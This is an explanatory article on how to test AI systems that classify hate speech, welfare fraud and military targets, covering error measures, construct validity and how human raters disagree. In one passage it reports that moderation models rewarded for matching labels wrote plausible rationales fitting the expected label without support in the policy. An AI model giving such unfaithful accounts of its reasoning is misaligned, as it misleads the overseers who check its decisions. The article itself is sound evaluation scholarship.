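# Testing AI systems that claim to make contested moral and legal classifications

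## What these systems claim to do and why no answer key exists

Governments, armies and internet companies use AI systems to sort cases into categories that carry a moral or legal judgment, such as hate speech or merely offensive speech, fraud or honest error, and fighter or civilian. Testing such a system means comparing its answers with the right ones. Anyone can check a program that reads postcodes by looking at the envelopes, but for moral and legal categories, establishing the right answers is most of the difficulty. People disagree about what belongs in the categories, and the facts that would settle a case are often unavailable.

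Three claims show the range. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) report in *CoPE* that their small language model of the same name detects 93% of the hate speech in a test set. The City of Amsterdam states in the Dutch register of government algorithms that its model for screening welfare applications for fraud and other errors is better than a staff member at picking out the ones worth investigating. According to a passage that iSideWith reposted from +972 Magazine's April 2024 investigation, Israeli intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom a military system called Lavender had selected, and found it 90% accurate in identifying an affiliation with Hamas.

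Organisations act on claims like these. Meta said in June 2026 that AI already does half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

### From a case to a flag

A classifier is a program that gives each case a score, usually between 0 and 1, which should rise with the likelihood that the case belongs to the category. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags cases that score above it. Amsterdam's welfare fraud model computed its score from 15 features of the applicant and sent anything above 0.56 to an investigator, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lowering the threshold makes the system flag more cases that belong to the category, but also more that don't. An error rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured, so a vendor who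 moves the threshold after the test has changed the system.

The traditional way to build a classifier starts from labels, which are the categories that people or institutions have assigned to cases. People sort thousands of posts into safe and unsafe under some policy, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its scores reproduce the sorting. The program never receives the written policy as input, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so it must infer the boundary between safe and unsafe from the sorted posts. If the people who did the sorting were harsher on one dialect than on another, the classifier can learn that bias too. A change of policy means retraining.

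A language model can instead take the policy as part of its input. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, set out how this works at Meta. The prompt joins a task instruction, the text of the policy and the content under review, sometimes with background such as the account's stated country and recent posts. The model writes out some reasoning and then a label, and the probability it assigns to the label "violation" serves as the score. Writing q for the whole prompt, y = 1 for a violation and τ for the threshold, the system flags the post when

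P(y = 1 | q) ≥ τ.

The developer sets τ on a separate batch of labelled cases to get the balance of errors the company wants. Someone who wants a different rule can edit the policy text without changing the model.

Some arrangements fall in between. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests models that receive ten past decisions for each label as examples, taken from the moderation service of the social network Bluesky. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) works from a library of decided cases, and the operator changes the policy by editing the library.

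Whether a policy-reading model or a classifier trained on labels performs better depends on the task. OpenAI found in October 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could outperform its policy-reading model. For a tester, it matters more that two people who disagree about a post can base their arguments on a written policy. If the classifier was trained on labels alone, the closest thing they have to a standard is more labels from the same source.

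The reasoning that a language model writes before its label is weak evidence that the label is correct. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model mainly for matching the final label, its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. Models first trained on worked demonstrations kept their explanations well organized, but more often produced plausible rationales that fitted the expected label without support in the policy. Liu and colleagues note that content moderation has no "safety compiler" to catch mistakes as a compiler catches certain programming errors.

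### What the measures count

Suppose a tester has 100 cases and somehow knows that 20 of them belong to the category. The system flags 25 cases, 15 of them correctly.

| | In the category | Outside the category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that belong to the category, here 20%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system correctly flags or correctly leaves unflagged, (15 + 70)/100 or 85%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category, 15/25 or 60%. Recall is the share of cases in the category that the system flags, 15/20 or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of cases outside the category that the system flags, 10/80 or 12.5%.

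Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the easiest to misuse. A system that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate on the same 100 cases, and even more accurate if the category were rarer.

The ten wrongful flags in the table are 10% of all cases, 12.5% of the cases outside the category and 40% of the flags. All three figures are correct, so a company can choose which to publicize. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives two figures for the same mistakes. It puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. It also puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram (quoted in Social Media Today), which means that fewer than one in ten Facebook removals were mistakes. By the middle of 2026, precision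 averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), though these figures cover the company's policies in general and not hate speech alone. None of Meta's figures includes the violating posts that stayed up. Social Media Today reasonably objects that a company will make fewer mistakes if it removes far less content.

The 90% reported for Lavender is also a measure of precision, although the report uses the word "accuracy". The staff sampled only people whom the system had already selected. One can use such a sample to estimate how many of the selected people were wrongly selected, but not how many militants the system missed or what share of civilians it flagged.

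Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. On one of the hate speech tests in *CoPE*, OpenAI's GPT-4o had 97% precision and 78% recall, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had 59% precision and 96% recall. Before calling either model the better filter, someone has to decide how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed insult.

In principle, an operator makes that trade by moving the threshold. This is harder with models that reason before they answer. The reasoning has often stated a conclusion before the model writes its label, so the score lands close to 0 or 1 even when a second run might conclude the opposite, and few scores fall in between for a threshold to separate. One remedy in the study by Liu and colleagues is to run the model several times on the same post and average the scores. If three runs give 0.99 and one gives 0.01, the average is 0.745, which better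 reflects the doubt about the case. On one task, most of the gain came within the first four runs. Another remedy is to have the model give a first label, answer some narrower questions about the evidence, and then label again. With precision at 90%, this raised recall on a different task from 5% to 59%. The model was the same in both conditions, so a tester needs to know how the developer extracted the score as well as which model produced it.

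All of this arithmetic depends on the two columns of the table being right. Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations, while employees told the newspaper that the systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Someone had to decide which posts were violations before anyone could count mistakes. Without knowing who decided and what rule they applied, an outsider cannot tell whether the company and its employees disagree about the same thing.

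### Three reasons the columns are hard to fill

Ground truth is a label that people accept as correct independently of the judgment under test. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* recalls Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, a comparison that was possible because somebody could weigh the ox. For hate speech, fraud and membership of an armed group, there may be no equivalent independent check, for three reasons. These reasons should be kept separate because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

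Two readers can agree on every fact about a post and still disagree about whether it is hate speech, because they mean different things by the term. A more capable model does not remove this difficulty. *Case as Judge* includes a collection of 50,000 posts in which a change of policy altered the labels of 10,000. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their model on identical posts with contradictory labels, each correct under the policy that came with it. One policy might prohibit slights against many groups, while another might prohibit only violent threats against a few. They conclude that the correct label for a post depends on the policy being applied.

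A tester can partly get around this problem by writing a working definition, a rule that turns the disputed concept into something people and systems can apply, and then checking whether the system follows it. Chakrabarti and colleagues required policies clear enough for independent readers to agree closely, with a score of at least 0.9 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. They concede that highly subjective categories may not reach that level. Even when a policy does, the answer key can be used to test only whether a system follows that policy, not whether the policy is a fair account of hate speech. Testing the broader claim requires collecting judgments from people who would draw the line in different places and reporting where they disagree.

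Kucharski describes how a dataset can hide disagreement between raters. Five people tagged the emotion in the Reddit comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and each chose a different set of tags. The dataset kept any tag that at least two people had chosen, which left only "approval", a tag that three of the five had not picked. A model trained on such consensus labels matched them better than 87% of the human raters did, though its F1 score was only 0.46. Kucharski argues that the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining votes, rather than a superhuman ability to read emotion.

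In other cases everyone agrees on the concept, but nobody can observe the fact that decides the case. Fraud, as people ordinarily understand it, requires an intention to deceive, and a missing payslip looks the same in the file whether the applicant hid it or lost it. Adding raters doesn't help, because ten caseworkers reading the same file can all agree and still be wrong. The tester needs evidence that neither the system nor the raters had, such as bank records or the result of a careful interview, for at least a sample of cases. If such evidence is unavailable, the honest course is to test a smaller claim, such as that the file contains an inconsistency.

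Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately narrowed their claim. They excluded from their policies any criterion that would require judging whether a statement was true or what its author intended. This is sensible for a system that receives only text, but it means that a good score on their test does not show that a system can apply a law under which the speaker's intention matters.

A remaining difficulty is that the only labels available often come from the institution whose judgment is in question. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by sampling content it has acted on and labeling it again under its own policies, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. Before Meta lets a new AI system make decisions, it compares the system with its "most experienced reviewers", according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). In the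 workflow that Liu and colleagues describe, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, which define the standard. In all these tests, an error is a departure from Meta's own considered view. This is an appropriate way to test whether the system applies the company's rules consistently, but it counts a mistake that the policy staff and the system share as a success.

Such a standard can also change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%, up from 0.06% to 0.07%, and attributes the apparent rise to changes in how Meta trained its reviewers and organised their work. The measured rate may therefore have risen without any change in the posts. A test can avoid depending on the institution's standard by taking its labels from outsiders who do not know how the institution or the system classified the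 cases, and by including cases on which the institution took no action.

Hate speech has no answer key mainly because people disagree about what counts as hate speech. Anyone can read the post, so a tester can do much of the testing by recruiting raters, provided the platform is not the only one to choose and instruct them. The poster's intention is a problem only under definitions that depend on it.

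When a welfare office looks for fraud, the applicant's state of mind is hidden, and the records come from the office itself. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations to predict which applications were "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports. An application can deserve investigation yet contain no fraud, so even perfect agreement with that label would not test whether the model can detect fraud.

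Lavender raises all three difficulties. It sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, according to the +972 investigation as quoted by Longreads (2024). Whether a loose connection makes someone a militant is a dispute about the concept. Few people could observe whether a given person had such a connection, and the staff who checked the sample belonged to the army that wanted to use the system. The Washington Times (2024) reported the Israeli military's reply that such systems are merely tools for analysts, who must verify each target independently. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

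## Turning the claim into a definition that can be tested

A company that claims its system detects hate speech has usually published a score. Turning the concept of hate speech into that score requires several decisions, which the company may never have written down. A tester has to work out what those decisions were before they can interpret the score.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which brings social science methods to AI testing, arranges these decisions in four levels. The background concept is everything that different people mean by a term. The systematized concept, or working definition, is the explicit definition someone selects from those meanings, including the observable signs that count. The measurement instruments apply that definition, and include the instructions for raters, any classifier that helps them and the formula that combines their answers. The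 measurements are the resulting labels and scores.

### From concept to measurement

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. They first pick the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. A definition such as "text that dehumanizes or offends" is too loose to apply, so they draw on linguistics and social psychology for patterns that a reader can find in the text, such as comparing a group to an animal or equating it with a disease. They count each pattern and add up the counts to measure the amount of demeaning text. Adding the counts is also a choice, because it gives a post with three mild comparisons a higher score than a post with one call to treat people like animals.

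The tester chooses raters only after settling the definition. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups bring experience that linguists may lack, and crowdworkers cost less but need more training. The choice of texts also matters, because the result holds only for the population they were sampled from.

Keeping the definition separate from the instrument helps a tester see which of the two an objection concerns. Suppose people with disabilities complain that the list leaves out a pattern they find demeaning, being called "inspirational". More training for the raters won't answer them, because they are objecting to the definition. But if a programming error drops one pattern from the sum, the tester can fix it without changing the definition.

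Many tests skip the definition. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used collections for measuring stereotypes in language models, rely on crowdworkers and a general description of what a stereotype is. According to Wallach and colleagues, the workers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalization about a group counts. When two workers' labels conflict, nobody can tell whether they read the sentence differently or meant different things by "stereotype."

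Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, add a political reason for writing the definition out. Choosing between two meanings of a word is a choice about values. A definition in ordinary language lets the people whom a system will affect debate that choice, which few of them could do if it appeared only in a formula.

### Four kinds of validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree and that supporting it takes several kinds of evidence. Writers classify this evidence differently. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) concisely defines the four kinds that matter most here.

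A test has content validity if it covers the whole concept, not only the part that is easy to score. A hate speech test built from comparisons with animals and diseases lacks content validity if it contains no slurs. A test that consists mainly of slurs also lacks it, since a system could pass with a word list.

Criterion validity is how well a test's results agree with a criterion, an outside measure that should be related to the concept. A tester could check whether the posts a system scores as hateful are also the ones that draw complaints from the groups they mention. The criterion must itself be sound, and an organised complaint campaign would make complaints an unreliable criterion.

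Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept. A second classifier built on the same working definition should rank the same posts in a similar order. But agreement is weak evidence of validity if both classifiers share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of models that score criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Models that all treat arrests as crimes would probably agree with one another, but they would all miss the crimes that led to no arrest. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how scores from Perspective API, an automated service for rating toxic language, became an accepted standard despite known biases. Two hate speech filters tuned to those scores may agree for that reason alone.

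A classifier has discriminant validity if its results don't agree strongly with measures of different concepts. Hateful posts are often angry, so a classifier could do fairly well by detecting anger. A tester can check for this by giving it angry posts about parking fines and polite posts arguing that a minority should lose the vote. If it flags the angry posts and passes the polite ones, it is measuring tone rather than hatefulness.

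Published tests often do badly on these last two checks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard tests that pair a fixed dataset with a scoring rule) and compared how the models ranked on each one. Benchmarks for bias, or for detecting unsafe content, often agreed only weakly with others with the same label, and some pairs ranked the models in opposite directions.

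Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly.

Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if a language model graded both than if both were meant to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove a benchmark is badly built, because a concept like bias may have several parts that need not occur together. Still, a buyer can't substitute one bias score for another.

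### Three targets under the word "fraud"

Suppose a welfare applicant declares an income of £1,000 a month and the office's records show a higher one. "Fraud" could mean at least three things in her case.

The claim that someone committed fraud could mean that she made a false statement with intent to gain. Establishing this requires showing that she made the statement, that it was false, that she knew it was or might be false, and that she intended to gain by it. England's Fraud Act 2006 defines fraud by false representation in roughly these terms and adds a requirement of dishonesty.

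The label "fraud" could mean an overpayment caused by mistake. A tester can check for this without knowing anyone's state of mind, by recalculating the payment from payslips and bank records and comparing it with what the office paid. The mistake may be the office's own. Jacobs and Wallach recount a fault that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and her benefit was reduced. A fraud model that used the £2,000 figure as her true income would wrongly classify an honest claimant as having hidden half her income.

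Or it could mean a file worth investigating, which was the target of Amsterdam's model. This is a judgment about how to spend staff time, and it depends on the backlog, the sum at stake and what investigators have found fruitful before. Even if the applicant has done nothing new, the right label for a file can change when the office hires more investigators.

Suppose an office thoroughly examines 100 files flagged by a system. Senior caseworkers agree that 60 deserved a look. Recalculation reveals 30 accidental overpayments, and there is convincing evidence of deliberate deception in 5 files. The system's precision is 60%, 30% or 5%, depending on which of these outcomes it is meant to identify, and the office could describe any of these figures in a press release as the system's success rate at detecting fraud.

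Replacing a target that is hard to measure with an easier one can do harm even when the model predicts the easier one well. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American health programmes that tried to find the patients with the greatest needs by predicting whose care would cost the most. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with comparable needs, so their past care had cost less. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

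### One post under a platform's policy and a criminal statute

What counts as hate speech also depends on whose rule the tester applies. For example, someone in a town's Facebook group might write this under a photograph of a coach outside a hostel for asylum seekers: "Another delivery. Somebody call pest control." The post contains no slur, names no group, and compares people to vermin only by implication.

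A platform writes its own policy and can change it at short notice. If the policy forbids dehumanizing comparisons, a moderator has to decide whether "pest control" is one and whether the policy lists asylum seekers as a protected group. The moderator can usually decide this from the post and its context, without asking what the author intended. If the post violates the policy, the platform usually removes it.

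A criminal court has to establish more to convict a person than a moderator does to classify a text. In England and Wales, the Public Order Act 1986 makes it an offence to publish threatening, abusive or insulting material with intent to stir up racial hatred, or where it is likely to do so in all the circumstances. The Act defines racial hatred as hatred against a group defined by colour, race, nationality, or ethnic or national origins. That definition doesn't cover asylum seekers as such, so a prosecutor would need to show that the post was aimed at people of a particular origin, and to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

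The pest control post could therefore break a platform's policy without being a crime. A company that has tested its system only against the policy should not advertise it as a detector of illegal posts. (A label such as "affiliated with Hamas" is separated by a similar gap from the legal question of whom an army may attack.)

### Whether the borderline post has a right answer

Before marking a system wrong about the pest control post, a tester needs some reason to think that there is a right answer. On one view, a rule and an authorised adjudicator determine that answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examines how far this works in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule against taking vehicles into a park plainly covers a car. Whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor is unsettled, because the people who made the rule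 had not thought about toy cars. Hart calls this the open texture of rules. In unsettled cases, whoever applies the rule has to make a "choice between open alternatives", guided by how closely the new case resembles the plain ones.

A post that calls people of some nationality vermin is like the car, and the pest control post is like the toy. If Hart is right, a system cannot be mistaken about the toy until someone with authority has ruled on it. When the platform's appeals panel rules, it chooses the official answer, so it would be unfair to count a system's earlier, different answers as errors.

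Hart thinks people should not want a policy long enough to cover every case, even as an ideal. Rule-makers cannot foresee all the facts, and they have not yet worked out what they would want in situations they never imagined, so if they settle every case in advance, they settle some "in the dark". Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, takes this to be Hart's main point, which is more about good policy than about the limits of words. The argument also applies to working definitions, because adding clauses until all the raters agree may produce labels that none of them would defend.

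Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, doubted that a rule's wording settles even the plain cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells his counterexample to a rule banning vehicles from a park, a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial there. Anyone would call the truck a vehicle, but Fuller held that nobody could say whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Posts that repeat a slur to report abuse raise the same problem. Under a working definition that lists forbidden words but omits the purpose of the ban, the victim's complaint will count as hate speech.

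Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, denied that judges have an open choice when the rules don't settle a case. He argued that they are still bound by the principles that best justify the law as a whole, and that those principles support one answer even if lawyers never agree on what it is. Shiner thinks Hart's own metaphors for judicial rule-making left him open to this criticism. If Dworkin is right, the appeals panel can get the pest control post wrong. Its ruling is then good evidence of the correct label but not ground truth, and a system that disagrees with the panel might be correct. But Dworkin had in mind legal systems with a long record of reasoned decisions. A policy that a company rewrites to suit its business may contain no principles deep enough to decide the case.

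On another view, the adjudicator is unnecessary and the distribution of judgments is itself the truth. If 60 of 100 raters find the post hateful, the correct answer is that people are split 60 to 40, and a system that is certain either way has missed that disagreement. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker recommendation that test designers take account of how ratings are distributed, because ideas of harm and bias vary between cultures.

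This suits a claim about how readers will react. It has trouble separating disagreement from error, since a few of the 40 may have thought the post was about rats. The figure also describes only the people who were asked, and residents of the hostel might divide 95 to 5. And it makes no sense for facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, such as whether an applicant committed fraud, which doesn't change if ten caseworkers split evenly over the file.

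The concept may instead stay open to reasonable dispute. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argues that using concepts such as art and democracy involves disputing their proper use. He imagines a bowling championship with no points and no official judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction or spin, and each has supporters who sincerely believe that it plays the game best. The supporters all admire the same model of good play but weigh its features differently, so their disagreement does not come from confusion. Readers of the pest control post might disagree in a similar way, with one giving most weight to the image of vermin and another to the fact that the post names nobody. A tester who takes this view would publish separate results under a broad definition and a narrow one instead of scoring the system against a single answer key.

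Strictly, neither hate speech nor fraud is what Gallie calls an essentially contested concept, because his first condition is that the concept credits some valued achievement. Fairness, to which Jacobs and Wallach apply his term, fits better. People may disagree about hate speech because they disagree about the values they think it offends, such as equality, which is central to Gallie's own account of democracy. Gallie also warns that some lasting disputes are simply confusion between two concepts that share a name. The argument over "fraud" is largely of this kind, and much of it should end once people separate the three targets.

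A tester can usually choose a test from the wording of the claim, without settling the philosophical questions. If the claim is that a system "follows our policy", the tester needs decisions from the policy's adjudicator to compare with the system's output. If the claim is that it "predicts what users will find hateful", the tester needs judgments from a range of users. If the claim is only that it "detects hate speech", the tester needs to report results under several definitions.

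### How often published tests define their subject

Makers of AI tests often don't do this work. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, with many possible definitions or no clear one. Nearly three in five benchmarks therefore had either a disputed definition (about 37%) or none (about 22%).

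Only 53.4% offered evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

The 47.8% is a rough figure because the reviewers' labels were also judgments. Pairs of reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 across all the questions, where 1 would be perfect. A contested definition is not a fault in itself, since stating it at least lets readers see which meaning a benchmark's makers chose. The gaps also matter outside research. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to play a significant part in showing that high-risk systems meet the accuracy requirements of the EU's AI Act.

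### Writing the claim down

As Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* (2026), a score supports a conclusion only alongside an account of what the system is supposed to be able to do. They offer researchers an "Evaluation Card" for recording such assumptions. For moral and legal categories, a form with seven entries covers the essentials. Both examples below are invented, but the welfare column uses Amsterdam's threshold.

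| Entry | Hate speech filter | Welfare screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Dehumanizing comparisons aimed at a protected group, under a dated version of the platform's policy | Applications that two senior caseworkers with the full file would refer for investigation |
| Authority to define it | The platform's policy team, with an appeals panel for disputed cases | The city council, through published rules for investigators |
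| Population | Public posts in English that users have reported | All new applications, including those that staff would normally wave through |
| Period | March to May 2026 | January to June 2026 |
| Threshold | Score of 0.80 or higher | Score above 0.56 |
| Consequence | Removal, with a right of appeal | An investigator reviews the file before any payment |
| Comparator | Trained moderators who see the same post and context | Caseworkers who select the same number of files |

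The entry for authority should name someone who can overrule the developer, so that the developer is not the only judge of its own system. The definition should specify the population just as carefully, because reported posts are not a fair sample of all posts, and a filter that does well on them may do much worse on the rest.

Stating the period is fair to both sides when the rules change. If the appeals panel decides in June that the pest control post is a violation, a test on posts from March to May should not count the system's earlier answer as an error. The consequence matters because an error rate that is acceptable for sending a post to a moderator may be far too high for closing an account.

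Vendors tend to be vague about the comparison they are making. Amsterdam's statement that its model picks out files better than a staff member does could mean that the model finds more of the right files or that it wastes fewer investigations. Unless the model and the staff member choose the same number of files from the same pile, using the same information, the comparison may only show that one of them was allowed to flag more people.

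## Collecting human judgments and finding out why they differ

Once the claim is written down, the tester needs labels from people, called raters. The choice of raters depends on what the claim form records about the category and who has authority to define it.

### Who should do the labelling

Lay people cost the least and are the right raters for a claim about what ordinary users will find hateful, but they are a poor substitute for people who know a policy well. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a finding by Waseem that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even when both had training. A tester who uses amateurs to check compliance with a narrow policy may therefore fault the system for not flagging posts that the policy allows.

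Members of the group a statement targets may recognise an insult that others miss, but a majority vote can override their judgment. *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "women should just stay in the kitchen". Four men might find it inoffensive while two women and another man object, so it is labelled "inoffensive" by four votes to three. Adding two more women could reverse the label without anyone changing their mind. The tester should fix the mix of raters before seeing any labels, and report each group's labels separately.

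Recruiting raters from the right group doesn't guarantee a single answer either. *IYKYK*, which deals with slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, argues that dividing raters into insiders and outsiders is too coarse, because insiders disagree about who may use such words and how. The work also harms the raters. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) want raters from targeted communities, but only as volunteers who receive proper pay, clear warnings about the content and mental-health support.

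Testing a claim about illegal speech requires several lawyers who work independently, because even lawyers cannot supply ground truth. Korre, in a doctoral thesis that used the hate speech laws of three countries to label posts, found that interpreting the law can be subjective too. In the welfare case, the experts are caseworkers or auditors, and at least some should come from outside the office whose decisions trained the model.

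### Rules or free judgment

The tester also has to decide whether raters should apply a rule or give their own opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Prescriptive labelling suits a company that wants to know whether a system follows its policy. If two raters disagree under this approach, either one of them misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need revising. Descriptive labelling is closer to an opinion survey, so disagreement may be what the tester wants to measure.

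Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment to show the difference. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

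| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa measures agreement after discounting matches due to chance, as explained below.) The control group is the most useful of the three for anyone judging someone else's test. Those raters had a formal question and a definition, yet they agreed no more than the people giving their opinions. If a vendor's raters worked from a one-sentence definition, the vendor has probably collected opinions.

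Raters may agree more when the decision is broken into narrower questions. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a pilot with 24 raters, some of whom applied the definition of hate speech in the Maltese Criminal Code. The rest answered a series of questions about each comment, such as whether it was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a threat, and the researchers then used a fixed formula to classify the comment from the answers. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54 with the legal definition and 0.69 with the questions. Some of that gain may come from the formula, since the second group did not make the final decision themselves.

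Both approaches have problems. No guidelines cover every post, so raters use their own views for the cases left out, and someone has to choose whose beliefs the guidelines will express. When raters judge freely, the tester cannot tell from the labels alone whether an unusual answer is a sincere opinion or a mistake. A study can also combine the two approaches. Dehghan and colleagues describe a study of comments on an Austrian newspaper's forum in which guidelines specified what counted as sexist, while raters used their own judgment to score its severity from 0 to 4.

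### What raters see, and how many of them

Without the photograph of the coach, "Another delivery. Somebody call pest control" could be a complaint about rats in a warehouse. Dehghan and colleagues report that Meedin and colleagues found crowdworkers struggled to tell whether a comment was harmful until they saw the original post, the replies and any images. Ljubešić and colleagues had people label the same comments with and without the surrounding discussion. The labels were more consistent when people could see the discussion, especially for replies.

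When the system reads only text, raters who see the photograph will mark it wrong for missing something it never received, but withholding the photograph from them may hide mistakes that matter a great deal to the people in the hostel. The best solution is to collect two labels, one from raters who see only what the system receives and another from raters who see everything. The difference between the labels roughly measures how much the missing information changes the judgments. In a welfare test, one group of caseworkers could judge the file alone and another could judge it with the bank records.

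The number of raters per case depends on whether the tester wants one label or the distribution of opinion. Many collections use three. In HateXplain, a widely used set of 20,148 posts, three crowdworkers labeled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Three is very few if people differ. Suppose that 60% of a population would call a post hateful. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will agree with them only 65% of the time, so more than a third of such posts would get the minority's label. With 25 raters, the majority matches the population's 85% of the time, but the estimated share still has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points in either direction. With 100 raters, the margin is about 10 points.

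Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens of raters per case, if not hundreds. They cite a study that recruited 641 people but only had the budget to ask about 15 posts. A tester with money for 3,000 labels can cover 1,000 posts with three raters each or 100 posts with 30 raters each. The first option is sensible if raters apply detailed guidelines and mostly agree, but the second would be better for testing a claim about what users find hateful.

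### Votes, adjudication and more than one reasonable answer

When raters disagree, the tester can ask an adjudicator to decide the case or leave the votes split. Adjudication suits a claim about a policy, because the policy has an authorised interpreter. Even then, the raters should first vote independently, and the tester should keep a record of those votes. If the raters discuss the case before voting, the most senior or most stubborn person may settle it, and the votes won't show how contested it was.

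Some tie-breaking rules favour conventional opinions. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a hate speech detection contest in which, when two raters contradicted each other, the organisers could accept the label of the "more reliable" one, meaning the one whose earlier labels had overlapped more with other people's. This rule would repeatedly overrule someone with unusual but consistent views. In *FairTransNLP*, Rosso, Taulé and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about majority votes and bringing in an extra rater to break ties. They prefer to keep the proportion of raters who chose each label. If four of six raters call a tweet sexist, its label is 0.67 sexist and 0.33 not sexist.

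Throwing out the disputed cases is worse. Dehghan and colleagues found that keeping only posts with unanimous ratings systematically removed the harder ones. In HateXplain, this would remove almost half the collection, since the raters disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers on HateXplain, and each classified about 69% of all test posts correctly but 80% or more of the undisputed ones. A vendor could therefore raise its reported accuracy by more than ten percentage points just by removing the disputed posts from the test.

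The form of the question matters as well. Most tests force raters to choose one answer, even if they think that two would be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this with asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. They separate three things that shape a forced answer, which are how people really interpret the case, lapses of attention, and the way people pick when they find several answers reasonable. In their notation,

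O = F(Eθ),

where θ lists the shares of raters who, on careful reflection, would accept each possible set of answers. The table E gives the chance that a lapse turns one set into another, F gives the chance that a rater who accepts a given set picks each single answer from it, and O is the distribution of forced answers that the tester sees.

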